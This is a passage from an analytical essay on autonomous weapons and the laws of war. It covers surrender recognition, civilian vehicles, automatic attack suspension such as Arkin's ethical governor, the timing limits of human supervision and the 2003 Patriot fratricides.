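Sparrow offers three possible standards for how reliably a weapon should recognise surrender. It could match what soldiers achieve in war, which is often poor. It could match soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check. Or it could come close to never attacking anyone who has surrendered, because the right not to be attacked is absolute and machine perception has no obvious upper limit. Someone who cares mainly about reducing deaths should accept the lowest standard, since a weapon that met it would do no worse than the soldiers it replaced. Sparrow does not choose between them, but thought in 2015 that even the lowest might be out of reach for some time. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, which weakens that forecast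 more than it weakens the argument about context.

### Surrendering to machines in Ukraine

Doubts about whether anyone can surrender to a machine arose well before autonomous weapons. According to US military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, an American helicopter crew in Iraq reported that two insurgents wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that they could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them. The crew had understood that the insurgents wanted to surrender, and the failure was in the legal advice, which at least one legal scholar has called wrong.

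Russian soldiers have since surrendered to uncrewed vehicles several times. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade attacked a position in Kharkiv Oblast with explosive drones and ground robots. According to the brigade's account in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025), soldiers in a wrecked dugout declared surrender when another robot approached, to stop it from blowing up. Remotely controlled drones then led them to Ukrainian lines, according to United24 Media. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* credits the surrender to the brigade's drone and robot operators. Charter 97 (2025), relaying a Washington Post report that two soldiers surrendered to a robot in the region that summer, also says that soldiers were operating the robot. Humans were therefore in control, and they almost certainly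 recognised the surrender themselves.

Reports differ on how autonomous an armed ground robot was when three Russian soldiers surrendered to it in January 2026. A video released by the manufacturer, DevDroid, shows the soldiers approaching the robot one by one, taking off their gear and lying down. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls the robot autonomous. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a surrender of three soldiers near Lyman that month and calls the vehicle remotely piloted. Futurism's *Sir Render* reports that the robot uses AI to identify targets. These descriptions can all be true, since software can mark people on a screen while an operator drives and decides whether to shoot. Identifying a target is also a different task from recognising that the target has surrendered. Most likely,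 a human recognised this surrender as well.

In another case, near Huliaipole, Russian soldiers heard a machine gun nearby and surrendered without knowing that they were dealing with a robot, according to a Ukrainian training officer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026). The officer describes Ukrainian soldiers making captures with a robot's support, which suggests that people handled the surrender, though the account does not identify who first noticed it.

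President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced in April 2026 that drones and ground robots alone had taken a Russian position and forced its defenders to surrender. DroneXL (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified this, and Zelenskyy did not say in the announcement who recognised the surrender. The Lowy Institute reports that Ukraine's defence minister put the number of such surrenders over the winter at more than 100, and the same limitations apply to that total.

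These cases show that soldiers can surrender to a machine when a person is watching through its camera, but not that software recognised a surrender. Most of the accounts come from the Ukrainian military, the government or a manufacturer, which all have reason to publicise successes and less reason to release any video of an operator missing a surrender and firing.

The Huliaipole case is also relevant to one of the technical remedies that Sparrow considers, a radio beacon that troops could use to signal surrender in a form any weapon would recognise. Ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles could carry one, but it is much less plausible that every infantryman would, let alone every insurgent. Soldiers who don't know what is shooting at them also would not know whether to use the beacon or raise their hands. Unless states agreed that only the beacon counts as surrender, the weapon would still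 have to recognise raised hands.

### Powerless against a drone

Umbrello and Wood raise a problem that better gesture recognition would not solve. They imagine a column of tanks in the desert during the 1991 Gulf War that meets an Iraqi platoon armed only with rifles. The Iraqis have no radio, no friendly troops or civilians are nearby, and their bullets cannot harm the tanks. Umbrello and Wood say the platoon is arguably hors de combat, although its members are armed and healthy and have not surrendered. If foot soldiers are travelling with the tanks, the same platoon can inflict casualties and is no longer hors de combat.

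They apply the same reasoning to an autonomous drone on its way to kill an insurgent leader. An armed company in the hills below cannot harm the drone, so it is arguably protected. If the drone were instead escorting a team on the ground, it would be allowed to attack the company. The company's behaviour and equipment are the same in both cases, so a camera pointed at it would record nothing that distinguishes them.

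Most armed forces would reject this reading, because they routinely attack enemies who cannot shoot back and often try to create such situations. Umbrello and Wood concede that a military supply train far from the front is a lawful target, and admit they have no direct answer to the objection. Wood has since moved in the other direction. A note in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that an enemy is truly defenceless only if he is in custody or incapacitated, since anyone else can still choose to go on fighting.

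Their practical conclusion does not depend on the controversial reading. Status can depend on facts the picture does not show, such as who controls a city district that morning, so they want commanders to be able to change a weapon's targeting rules while it is operating. They say explicitly that the law requires judgements current weapons may be unable to make. In the truck case, the officer cannot change the rules she set at 14:00 because her munition has no radio link.

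### Does it help to target only vehicles and radars?

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that these recognition problems are mostly irrelevant because, as Wood notes, the great majority of such weapons, in use or in development, target objects. An incoming missile has no crew, and a weapon built to destroy radars does not need to recognise surrender.

The reply works for missiles, drones and other targets with nobody on board. A radar station has a crew, but if the weapon homes only on the radar's signal, the crew can in effect stop it by switching the radar off, because the station then no longer matches the target profile. This would not work against a weapon that stores the signal's location.

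A tank crew has no such switch. Suppose a loitering munition is searching for tanks and the crew of one decides to surrender. According to Sparrow, crews usually do this by turning the turret to the rear, opening the hatches, and climbing on top of the tank or standing beside it. The engine is still warm and the hull is the same shape, so the tank still matches the munition's target profile. Following the convention has put the crew outside the armour and within a few metres of where the warhead will explode.

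The law is not clear on whether a weapon may attack a tank whose crew has surrendered. An abandoned tank may remain a lawful target because it is still military equipment and its owners could recover it. Article 41 forbids making the crew "the object of attack", but Umbrello and Wood read this as allowing some harm to people who are hors de combat but close to the fighting. A defender of the munition could therefore claim that it attacked the tank and killed the crew incidentally. That description is strained if everyone in the effect area had surrendered and the attacker could have destroyed the tank ten minutes later. Sparrow holds that surrendered forces have a right not to be attacked, even when the attack is aimed only at their weapons, because it can still kill them.

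A tank crew's surrender is one of the easier kinds for a machine to recognise. A reversed turret, open hatches and people standing on the hull are large, distinctive features, and Sparrow thinks it plausible that robots could detect them. The weapon would need a camera that can resolve these features and software that looks for them. Some anti-tank weapons find their targets by sound or ground vibrations, so they cannot detect open hatches. Wood acknowledges in a note that surrendering crews, and the wounded who may lie around their vehicles, are a further challenge, but says it can be overcome.

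Engineers could also restrict the weapon to units that are firing at that moment, since these have plainly not surrendered. Sparrow objects that enemy troops would soon learn to hold their fire whenever the weapon was near, which would be legal. An army might still value a weapon that stopped the enemy from firing just by circling overhead, but it could not use that weapon against tanks that were moving but not firing.

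### When nobody could survive

A weapon is not unlawful merely because soldiers sometimes surrender too late for anyone to spare them. A heavy torpedo can run for up to forty minutes before it hits. If the target ship surrenders in that time and nobody can stop the torpedo, Sparrow calls the result a tragedy but not a war crime, provided the ship had given no sign of surrender at launch. He describes such weapons as being on a "tight leash" because they choose among a few targets that a person has just observed. A weapon that searches a wide area for a long time is on a "long leash" and is much more likely to encounter someone who has already surrendered.

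As Sparrow notes, the risk does not simply grow with time, because troops normally take surrendered soldiers away. The number waiting then levels off, like the number of civilians in the officer's square. But if two soldiers surrender each hour and nobody collects them, ten could be waiting after five hours. Armies have a particular interest in sending autonomous weapons to places where they have no troops of their own to collect soldiers who surrender.

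Using weapons that target people and cannot recognise surrender or incapacity may at some point amount to denial of quarter. Article 40 of Additional Protocol I forbids ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening the enemy with this, or fighting on that basis. The ICRC argues that using such weapons may violate the ban, depending on the circumstances. The danger is greatest with swarms or other large-scale use. Wood, who disagrees with the ICRC about much else, takes a similar view that a weapon that guaranteed the death of every enemy soldier would be impermissible. Weapons that target people arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise who is out of the fight, unless users deploy them in a way that makes this unnecessary, for instance for a single strike that cannot be followed by another on the wounded.

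A single munition that strikes a group of soldiers may kill a man who was about to surrender, but the survivors can still give up afterwards. If fifty munitions keep searching a trench for anything shaped like a warm human body, soldiers wounded by the first explosions will match the target profile again, as will anyone who climbs out with his hands raised. The attacker could expect this when activating the weapons, even without wanting it.

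Artillery can also shell a trench for hours without stopping for soldiers who try to surrender. But a barrage is aimed at an area rather than at individual survivors, and it eventually ends, after which advancing infantry can take prisoners.

Whether the fifty munitions break the law may depend on the commander's intention. Sparrow asks whether the ban only forbids deliberately denying the enemy any chance to surrender, or also requires attackers to safeguard that chance. The commander might sincerely wish that the munitions were better at recognising surrender, and so would not violate the ban on the narrower reading. Attackers generally have no duty to offer the enemy an explicit opportunity to surrender before they strike, which favours that reading. However, the protocol also forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that nobody will survive, and the commander seems to be doing this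 if the munitions will foreseeably keep striking until nobody is left. Sparrow remained undecided about long-leash weapons. The ICRC considers the difficulty one reason to ban all autonomous weapons that target people.

### When the farmer gets his truck back

Soldiers can at least try to signal to a weapon that they have stopped fighting. In the truck case, the truck looked the same after the army returned it to the farmer, and neither he nor anyone else had a recognised signal to show that it was back in civilian use.

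According to the ICRC, a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers is a military objective only while that use lasts. The farmer's case is harder than surrender in one important respect, because the law does not require him to express anything, whereas Wood points out that a surrendering soldier must make himself clear. In case of doubt, Additional Protocol I presumes that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes are civilian. Using a weapon that strikes any six-wheeled truck reverses that presumption.

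Such vehicles are common in war. Wood notes that both Russia and Ukraine, short of equipment, have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, make rapid assaults and evacuate the wounded. The same van could carry an assault team in the morning, which makes it a target, and work purely as an ambulance in the afternoon, which can give it special protection. In the evening it might return to civilian deliveries. Wood argues that armies which regularly use civilian vehicles must mark them. That would help a sensor as long as the marks were accurate, but a farmer who drove his truck home with the marks still on it would be in more danger than if it had never been marked.

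An object can also be a military objective because of its purpose, meaning the use the enemy plans for it. If the army intends to take the truck back at dawn, an attacker might argue that it is still a target while it stands in the farmer's yard overnight. A munition's sensors cannot detect such plans, and the ICRC considers the clues to them too subtle and context-dependent to include in a target profile.

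A weapon that had followed this truck since morning might do better. It could detect soldiers unloading the crates, a man in ordinary clothes getting in, and the truck then leaving the convoy and turning towards a farm. Even so, the man might be a soldier out of uniform going to fetch more ammunition. A scout who saw the handover and spoke to the farmer would have more information than the munition could collect from the air.

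The ICRC proposes limiting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks. The officer's target profile would then have to exclude all six-wheeled trucks that could be mistaken for civilian ones, including the two army trucks carrying ammunition.

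## Could the weapon suspend its own attack?

Taking six-wheeled trucks out of the target profile would have saved the farmer and the displaced family. It would not help a woman who walks up to a tank, because the tank is a lawful target and stays in the profile. Automatic suspension might help her. In automatic suspension, the weapon itself holds or abandons a strike when its sensors detect a protected person or a changed situation.

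### What happens after the alarm

A weapon with this function would go through four steps:

1. It watches the surroundings of the target until the last moment at which it can still turn away.
2. If its software rates something in view as a likely civilian, it raises an alarm.
3. The weapon holds. A loitering munition pulls out of its dive and circles, and a gun stops firing.
4. It then resumes the strike, sends a request to a human, or abandons the strike altogether.

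Suspending an attack is fairly easy for a munition that can loiter. Suppose the officer's munition is over the well at 14:15, detects the woman and two children, and starts to circle. They leave ten minutes later. The munition can stay up until 15:00, so the delay makes very little difference to the officer.

Resuming the attack is harder because the munition needs evidence that the three have gone. Losing sight of them isn't enough, since they may be under a tree. In Kabul, one of the boys climbed into the car that the missile was about to hit. Software that resumed as soon as the courtyard looked empty could have continued the attack with him inside the car. A safer rule would be to resume only after tracking as many people out of the area as came in, and to abandon the strike if the software loses count.

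A weapon that pauses to consult a human needs a radio link and a default for when nobody answers. If it strikes after 20 seconds of silence, then whenever the link is jammed, pausing only delays the strike by 20 seconds. If it abandons the strike instead, an enemy can protect the target by jamming the link. An army will dislike that default, but the alternative puts civilians at greater risk.

Automatic suspension works best for civilians near a lawful target. It would not have helped the farmer or the displaced family, because nothing about their trucks would have triggered an alarm from the sensors.

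### Human crews already do this

Crews have steered weapons away from civilians after release, so it is physically possible to divert a weapon in flight. On 9 September 2015, a coalition drone attacked an ISIS checkpoint near Shaddadi in Syria, and a motorcycle approached after the weapon had left the aircraft. According to the US Department of Defense's account, quoted in the BBC's *How "shift cold" works*, the aircrew sent the weapon into an empty field. Choosing a new place for a weapon to land while it is in flight is called "shifting cold".

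On 6 September 2026 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) launched a munition at a Hamas member walking in the Gaza Strip, and a group of people then came near him. The IDF said in a statement carried in Ynet News' *IDF releases footage* that it could not cancel the munition after launch, so it diverted it. The munition hit a nearby building. Israel National News' *Moments before striking terrorist* (2026) reports that the impact damaged the building and that it is not known whether any civilians were inside.

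Some loitering munitions have a built-in function for suspending an attack, usually called "wave-off". Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine* explains that the operator of the American Switchblade, a small missile with a camera, can call off a strike if the situation changes. The operator can reportedly do so until four seconds before impact, and American troops have reportedly used the function more than a dozen times to avoid killing civilians.

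In all of these cases, a human noticed the civilians and made the decision. No public record appears to show a weapon abandoning a strike because its own software had detected a civilian. The cases also come from armed forces that had good reason to publicise them. But they show that what the weapons lack is mostly the ability to recognise civilians. If software could reliably detect the motorcycle, it could send the same steering commands that the crew sent.

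### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to put the decision to hold fire into software. His group built a prototype "ethical governor" for the US Army. The software sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and it blocks attacks that break a stored rule.

The governor first turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It compares these with a list of prohibitions taken from the law of war and from the mission's rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force). It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies or if no rule requires the attack. Otherwise, it searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination with the least expected harm. If even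 that combination would do too much harm for a target of that importance, the aircraft does not fire. After a block, the software reports which rule was responsible, so that a commander or the planning software can look for another option.

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in a simulator. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the control software's proposed attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release position from which a bomb would damage neither building, and it allowed the attack even though the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

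The taxi shows that the governor weighs the expected harm against the importance of the target, rather than holding fire whenever civilians are nearby. It does this using a table of values that the researchers made up for the demonstration.

Neither scenario tested a late arrival, because the cemetery, the buildings and the taxi were there from the start and did not move. The simulator also supplied the facts about them, so the demonstration showed that the rules worked when the software already knew what was around the target. Arkin's group called accurate recognition a major assumption of the research. The governor also acts before release, so if a second taxi had driven up while the bomb was falling, nothing in the published design would have steered the bomb away.

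The army study ended in 2009, according to Georgia Tech's *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* (2010). Arkin, Wagner and colleagues have since returned to the subject in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, with funding from DARPA and two co-authors from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. They are now designing a test in which a simulator generates many variants of a mission. The weapon receives "autonomous readiness levels" that depend partly on its behaviour in them. Level 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, level 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher levels mean that it exceeds that minimum.

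Arkin and colleagues again use the example of the convoy between the hospital, the apartments and the taxi. Their method is still under development, and they give no scores for any weapon. A simulator that generates variants of the example could include one in which the taxi arrives late, which the original demonstration did not.

### A weapon that can only refuse

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, think Arkin's approach is too ambitious because software that reasons about proportionality and weighs competing interests could make a fatal mistake at many points. They propose "minimally-just" AI, which can only refuse to attack. People would still choose the target, but if the weapon then recognised an unexpected protected site, sign of surrender or protected symbol such as a red cross, it would stop carrying out the order and follow a fail-safe instruction.

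Software that suspends an attack when it detects a red cross is attractive because its errors mostly don't increase the danger to civilians. The army loses a strike if the software detects a red cross that isn't there, and if it misses a real one, the strike goes ahead as it would have without the software.

Galliott and Scholz describe a concept and report no prototype or test. The concept is also a narrow remedy for late arrivals, because most civilians carry no protected symbol. One of their examples is a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses. This is a clear case of late arrival, but a passenger train has no emblem, isn't a protected site on a map, and cannot surrender, so the software they describe would probably not have stopped the bomb.

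Most related work since then has aimed to help people make targeting decisions. The engineering magazine *create* describes Athena AI, an Australian system that leaves the decision to attack to a soldier. It identifies people and places on a battlefield and flags those that must not be targeted, including civilians, hospitals and enemy troops who have surrendered.

Armed forces could require emblem recognition now, since it is one of the easier tasks for a camera. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published in April 2026, states that the US Defense Department does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian actors. The article proposes pass/fail tests in which an algorithm must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. *A next-generation protective emblem*, by Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, instead suggests changing the emblem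 so that autonomous weapons could also detect it at frequencies outside visible light. The Just Security article calls the search for a new emblem important but the existing proposals too technically demanding for wide adoption.

### How far out must the weapon look?

A weapon that checks only its effect area will miss people who are about to enter it. Let r be the radius of the effect area, and let τ be the number of seconds before impact after which nothing can stop the strike. A person moving at speed v covers a distance of vτ in that time. Anyone who could be inside the effect area at impact must therefore be within this distance of the target at the last moment for stopping:

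R = r + vτ

Suppose r is 30 metres and τ is 8 seconds. For someone walking briskly at 2 metres per second, R is 30 + 16 = 46 metres. For a car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), it is 30 + 120 = 150 metres. Area grows with the square of the radius, so for the car the weapon has to watch (150/30)² = 25 times its effect area.

If the target is moving too, the two speeds can add up. If a truck and an oncoming car are each travelling at 15 metres per second, the gap between them closes at 30 metres per second.

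| Who might arrive | Speed relative to the target | Radius to watch | Multiple of the effect area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone standing still | 0 m/s | 30 m | 1 |
| A walker | 2 m/s | 46 m | 2.4 |
| A car | 15 m/s | 150 m | 25 |
| A car approaching a moving truck | 30 m/s | 270 m | 81 |

The delay τ includes the time it takes the software to process the picture and the munition to turn, as well as the last stretch of flight. Requiring two seconds of consistent sightings before the software raises an alarm reduces false alarms, but it raises τ to 10 seconds and the radius for cars to 180 metres. Cutting τ to 4 seconds reduces that radius to 90 metres, which gives a circle with nine times the effect area.

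A smaller warhead is of limited help. With an effect radius of 10 metres and the original 8 seconds, the weapon must still detect cars up to 130 metres away, because a car travels 120 metres in that time.

In March 2018 a British Reaper drone fired at an ISIS vehicle in eastern Syria and killed a civilian on a motorbike. The Ministry of Defence said he had crossed the target area at the last minute, according to the BBC's *Syria war*. If he was riding at 15 metres per second, he would have been 150 metres away ten seconds before the strike, and a camera zoomed in on the vehicle could easily have missed him.

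Zooming out to cover a wider area reduces the detail a camera captures. In its first experiment, the Croatian software found 95% of people at 2.5 centimetres per pixel. To cover a circle with a radius of 150 metres at that level of detail, a camera would need 12,000 pixels in each direction. A 4K camera has 3,840 on its long side, so each pixel would cover almost 8 centimetres if the image spanned the circle's 300-metre width. The software's detection rate had already fallen to 14% at about 6 centimetres per pixel.

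Designers can partly solve this problem by providing fine detail only in the middle of the image. Pedestrians matter only within 46 metres, and the weapon needs less detail to detect cars farther out. Motorcycles are still difficult because they are as fast as cars, so the weapon must detect them at the same distance, but they are not much bigger than people.

### How sure must the software be?

Most of the cars in the larger circle will not be in danger at impact. If cars are spread evenly and drive in all directions, only one in 25 of those within 150 metres at the last moment for stopping the attack will be within 30 metres at impact. A weapon that suspended its attack for every car in the larger circle would usually do so unnecessarily. Software can predict the cars' paths and ignore those driving away, at the risk that one of them turns round.

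The same problem comes up when the software is unsure whether it has found a person at all. Detectors give each object a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the alarm goes off. A low threshold catches more civilians and causes more needless suspensions. Here is an invented example with 1,000 planned strikes, 50 of them with civilians in the area to be watched:

| Alarm threshold | Civilians detected | False alarms when nobody is there | Strikes that go ahead with civilians present | Needless suspensions |
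|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 1% | 25 | about 10 |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 10 | 95 |
| Low | 90% | 30% | 5 | 285 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium prevents 15 strikes with civilians present but adds about 85 needless suspensions, or roughly six for each strike prevented. Lowering it from medium to low adds 38 needless suspensions for each strike prevented.

Whether 38 is too many depends on how bad the two errors are. Suppose a strike with civilians present is k times as bad as a needless suspension, and p is the chance that civilians are there, given everything the weapon has sensed. Striking then has an expected cost of pk, and holding has an expected cost of 1 − p. Holding is better whenever:

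p > 1 / (1 + k)

If k is 20, the weapon should hold whenever the chance of civilians is above 4.8%. In the village from the earlier calculation, that chance was 7.6% before any sensor reading. If the weapon's sensor has a 10% false-alarm rate and detects civilians 80% of the time, a "clear" report lowers the chance to 1.8%, and the strike can go ahead. If the sensor has the same false-alarm rate but detects civilians only 30% of the time, a "clear" report leaves the chance at 6%, so by this calculation the weapon should hold in that village whatever the sensor reports.

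The right value of k varies widely with the consequences of a needless suspension. For a munition that targets trucks, it may mean trying again in ten minutes, while for a gun that defends a warship against missiles, it could mean the loss of the ship.

The threshold for suspending an attack is a moral and legal choice as much as a technical one, so it matters who sets it. The engineers will set a default, and the force that buys the weapon can change it after testing. In Arkin's design, the mission's certainty thresholds are set before the operation starts, while changing the stored rules from the law of war requires permission from two people. A commander under fire has a reason to want fewer suspensions, so the state could fix a minimum level of caution that commanders can raise for a mission but not lower.

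Someone also has to decide what the weapon does when its software reports no civilians. If it strikes unless the software detects a civilian, it will also strike when it is too dark for its camera to see one. Arkin's governor allows the weapon to fire only if the software is sufficiently certain of the target. A designer could add a similar condition for bystanders by letting the weapon strike only if it had enough light and a clear view of the whole area it was supposed to watch. Such a weapon would strike less often, especially in towns and woods.

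### An enemy who knows the rule

Once the enemy learns that a weapon holds fire near civilians, he can fake their presence or keep real ones close by.

Galliott and Scholz respond to the risk of fakes by arguing that abusing a protected symbol is perfidy, and that an army can check suspicious emblems with the Red Cross. They also have the weapon refuse to attack only when a symbol is *unexpected*. If planners have already established that a red cross on a roof is false, it does not stop the attack. This works when people have studied a particular target. An officer who activates a munition over 25 square kilometres has no expectations about most of the roofs in that area, so any emblem on them would be unexpected and any fake would work at least once.

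A related worry is that the weapon's image software could be fooled. Researchers altered a stop sign so that it looked merely worn to a person, and image software classified it as a speed limit sign every time. Someone could disguise a red cross in a similar way, or paint one that only the weapon's camera would recognise. Galliott and Scholz cite another team's test, in which altered signs did not fool software that first had to find the sign in the whole scene, as a weapon would. The result is encouraging but limited, since it concerns one kind of attack on traffic signs, and Galliott and Scholz ask for further research. They also want the software and its training images to be public so that outsiders can look for weaknesses, though this would let an enemy look for them too.

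A successful fake usually stops only one strike by one weapon, and the attacking army can then look again or send soldiers. Losing the strike is a real setback, but it is much less serious than striking a genuine hospital.

Human shields are a harder problem because the civilians are real. Just Security argues that an enemy's criminal misuse of emblems does not remove the attacker's obligation to protect civilians, and the same holds for shields. But a weapon that always holds fire near civilians is stricter than the law, which allows some incidental harm if it isn't excessive. An enemy who knew the weapon would always hold fire could also use shields more often, putting more civilians in danger. If the weapon has a communications link, it could refer such cases to a human, whose decision would be harder to predict. Without a link, its designers have to choose in advance whether it suspends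 the attack or continues and kills the civilians. For most targets, losing the strike seems the smaller harm, because the army will probably get another chance.

### The munition comes down somewhere

An aborted munition still has to land somewhere. The American crew had an empty field within reach in 2015, but the Israeli munition hit a building that may have had people in it. Diverting it could still have been the right decision if the alternative was hitting a group in plain view, but a weapon that diverted itself would need some basis for selecting the building.

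The best solution is for the user to choose, before activation, sites where an aborted munition is allowed to crash. Some models instead explode in mid-air or fly home to land, but fragments from a mid-air explosion still fall on anyone below.

A crash site, like the rest of the engagement area, can change after it is chosen. A field that was empty at 14:00 may have a family resting in it at 14:40, so the weapon needs to check the field as well. It also has to keep enough power to get there. At 100 km/h, a site two kilometres away takes 72 seconds to reach, and a munition that circles over the well until its battery is nearly empty can no longer reach it.

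Aborting an attack late leaves the fewest options. A bomb or missile that cannot climb again and is eight seconds from its target, flying at 40 metres per second, has about 320 metres left to travel, so it will come down in the same neighbourhood. This is a reason to raise the alarm early, even though early alarms are more often wrong.

### Switched off, or trusted too much

Soldiers tend to switch off alarms that are repeatedly false. Venkat and Anjali found that false alarms can multiply in unfamiliar places, so a weapon that gave few on the test range could give many at the front. A commander who loses three valid targets in a morning because the weapon mistook bushes for people will want the suspension function switched off.

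The suspension function could be made hard to remove. Arkin's two-person rule is one model, and Galliott and Scholz want the weapon to log each refusal for later review. A log could also record who disabled the function and when. Making the function hard to remove doesn't reduce false alarms, though, and a force that finds the weapon useless may buy one without the function. Just Security suggests that senior commanders certify before deployment that a targeting system works with the civilians and aid organisations in their region, which would at least reveal some of these problems before the fighting starts.

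Commanders may take more risks if the weapon can suspend its own attack. If this function prevents a share d of the strikes that would otherwise harm civilians, its benefit disappears once commanders use the weapon where the danger to civilians is 1/(1 − d) times as high. That is five times the original danger for a function that prevents 80% of those strikes, but only about 1.4 times for one that prevents 30%.

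Commanders could pass either limit without noticing. The chance of catching a bystander was about 240 times as high in the village as in the officer's square. If she sent the munition to the village because it "checks for civilians", even the better function would leave the danger there almost 50 times as high as in the square with no function. The ICRC's position that technical features alone do not amount to all feasible precautions is partly a safeguard against this reasoning.

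A state could require commanders to decide whether to approve each mission as if the weapon could not suspend its own attack, so that any suspension would be extra protection for civilians. This would remove the temptation to rely on the suspension function when approving missions, but it would also remove much of the military reason to pay for it.

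## Can a human supervisor step in in time?

Under human supervision, someone watches the activated weapon and can stop it. The main reason for this is that a person watching the weapon's video may notice a child whom the software missed. Supervision can work well when the supervisor has minutes to act, but it is much less reliable in the last seconds before a strike.

### Five requirements

Suppose the officer in the truck case had a munition with a camera and a radio link. To save the displaced family, she would need:

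- a current picture of the area, including the road the family is on
- a working link to the munition
- enough time to understand what she sees
- the authority to stop the strike without first asking a superior
- a munition that obeys, and can still turn away when her command arrives

Supervision fails if any one of these is missing. In Kabul, the CIA's warning came when the missile was already in the air. When the scout told the officer at 14:35 that the farmer had his truck back, the officer had the information but no link to the weapon.

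If each of the five requirements holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold 59% of the time (0.9⁵). They are not independent, since the picture and the stop command often travel over the same radio link. If those two always fail together, all five requirements hold 66% of the time, so supervision still fails about one time in three.

### Eight seconds

The munition in the earlier example of automatic suspension could not avoid a strike in its last eight seconds. Suppose the software needed one of those seconds to process the picture, and the munition needed the other seven to turn away. If a human replaces the software, the sequence might look like this:

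| Step | Alert supervisor | Slow supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| The video reaches her screen | 0.5 s | 2 s |
| She notices the civilian | 1 s | 18 s |
| She understands the situation and decides | 2 s | 10 s |
| Her command reaches the munition | 1 s | 3 s |
| The munition turns away | 7 s | 7 s |
| Total | 11.5 s | 40 s |

These times are assumptions, except for the 18 seconds, which is about how long the online workers took to find a person in a drone picture when they knew one was there.

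Even the alert supervisor needs 11.5 seconds, 3.5 more than the eight-second limit. She can save someone who comes into view 12 seconds before impact, but not 10. If the munition can turn away until four seconds before impact, as the Switchblade reportedly can, her total falls to 8.5 seconds. A car at 54 km/h covers about 170 metres in 11.5 seconds and 600 metres in 40, so she would have to watch a wider area than the software does.

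The supervising officer has a much better chance of stepping in when the warning comes minutes ahead. If a scout on the southern road had radioed her when the displaced family drove in, she would have had most of ten minutes to call the munition off. She would not have needed to know which truck it would strike, because she could have stopped it altogether.

A supervisor can do more about civilian trucks that match the target profile, or a truck that has returned to civilian use, than about a bystander who runs up at the last moment. The weapon's own sensors can react to the bystander faster than a supervisor can, if they can detect her.

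### What the Patriot crews saw

The American Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Crews could therefore stop a mistaken attack, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq they shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The people at risk were aircrew rather than civilians, but the Patriot crews had to notice that something matching the target profile was not a proper target, as anyone supervising an autonomous weapon must.

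The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did.

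All the evidence the battery crew had pointed to a missile, but much of it was unreliable. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircrew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.

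The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought more information about the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the aircraft as friendly. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained its crews to engage early and trust the system.

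According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after it was classified as a missile. That is far longer than eight seconds, but extra time does little to help a supervisor who has no other source of information.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before each engagement. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. It destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

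CENTCOM gives a different account, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In it, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident because their reports agreed, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since Hawley calls the director's order tantamount to an order to engage. If Hawley is right, the director had authority over a weapon that obeyed, but did not realise what it would do in response to the order. In CENTCOM's account, having more supervisors made the error worse, because each group treated the others' mistake as confirmation.

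Of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units in that campaign, nine hit ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) notes that this is an error rate of 18%. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operator training did not cover this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Afterwards, a general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant during "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

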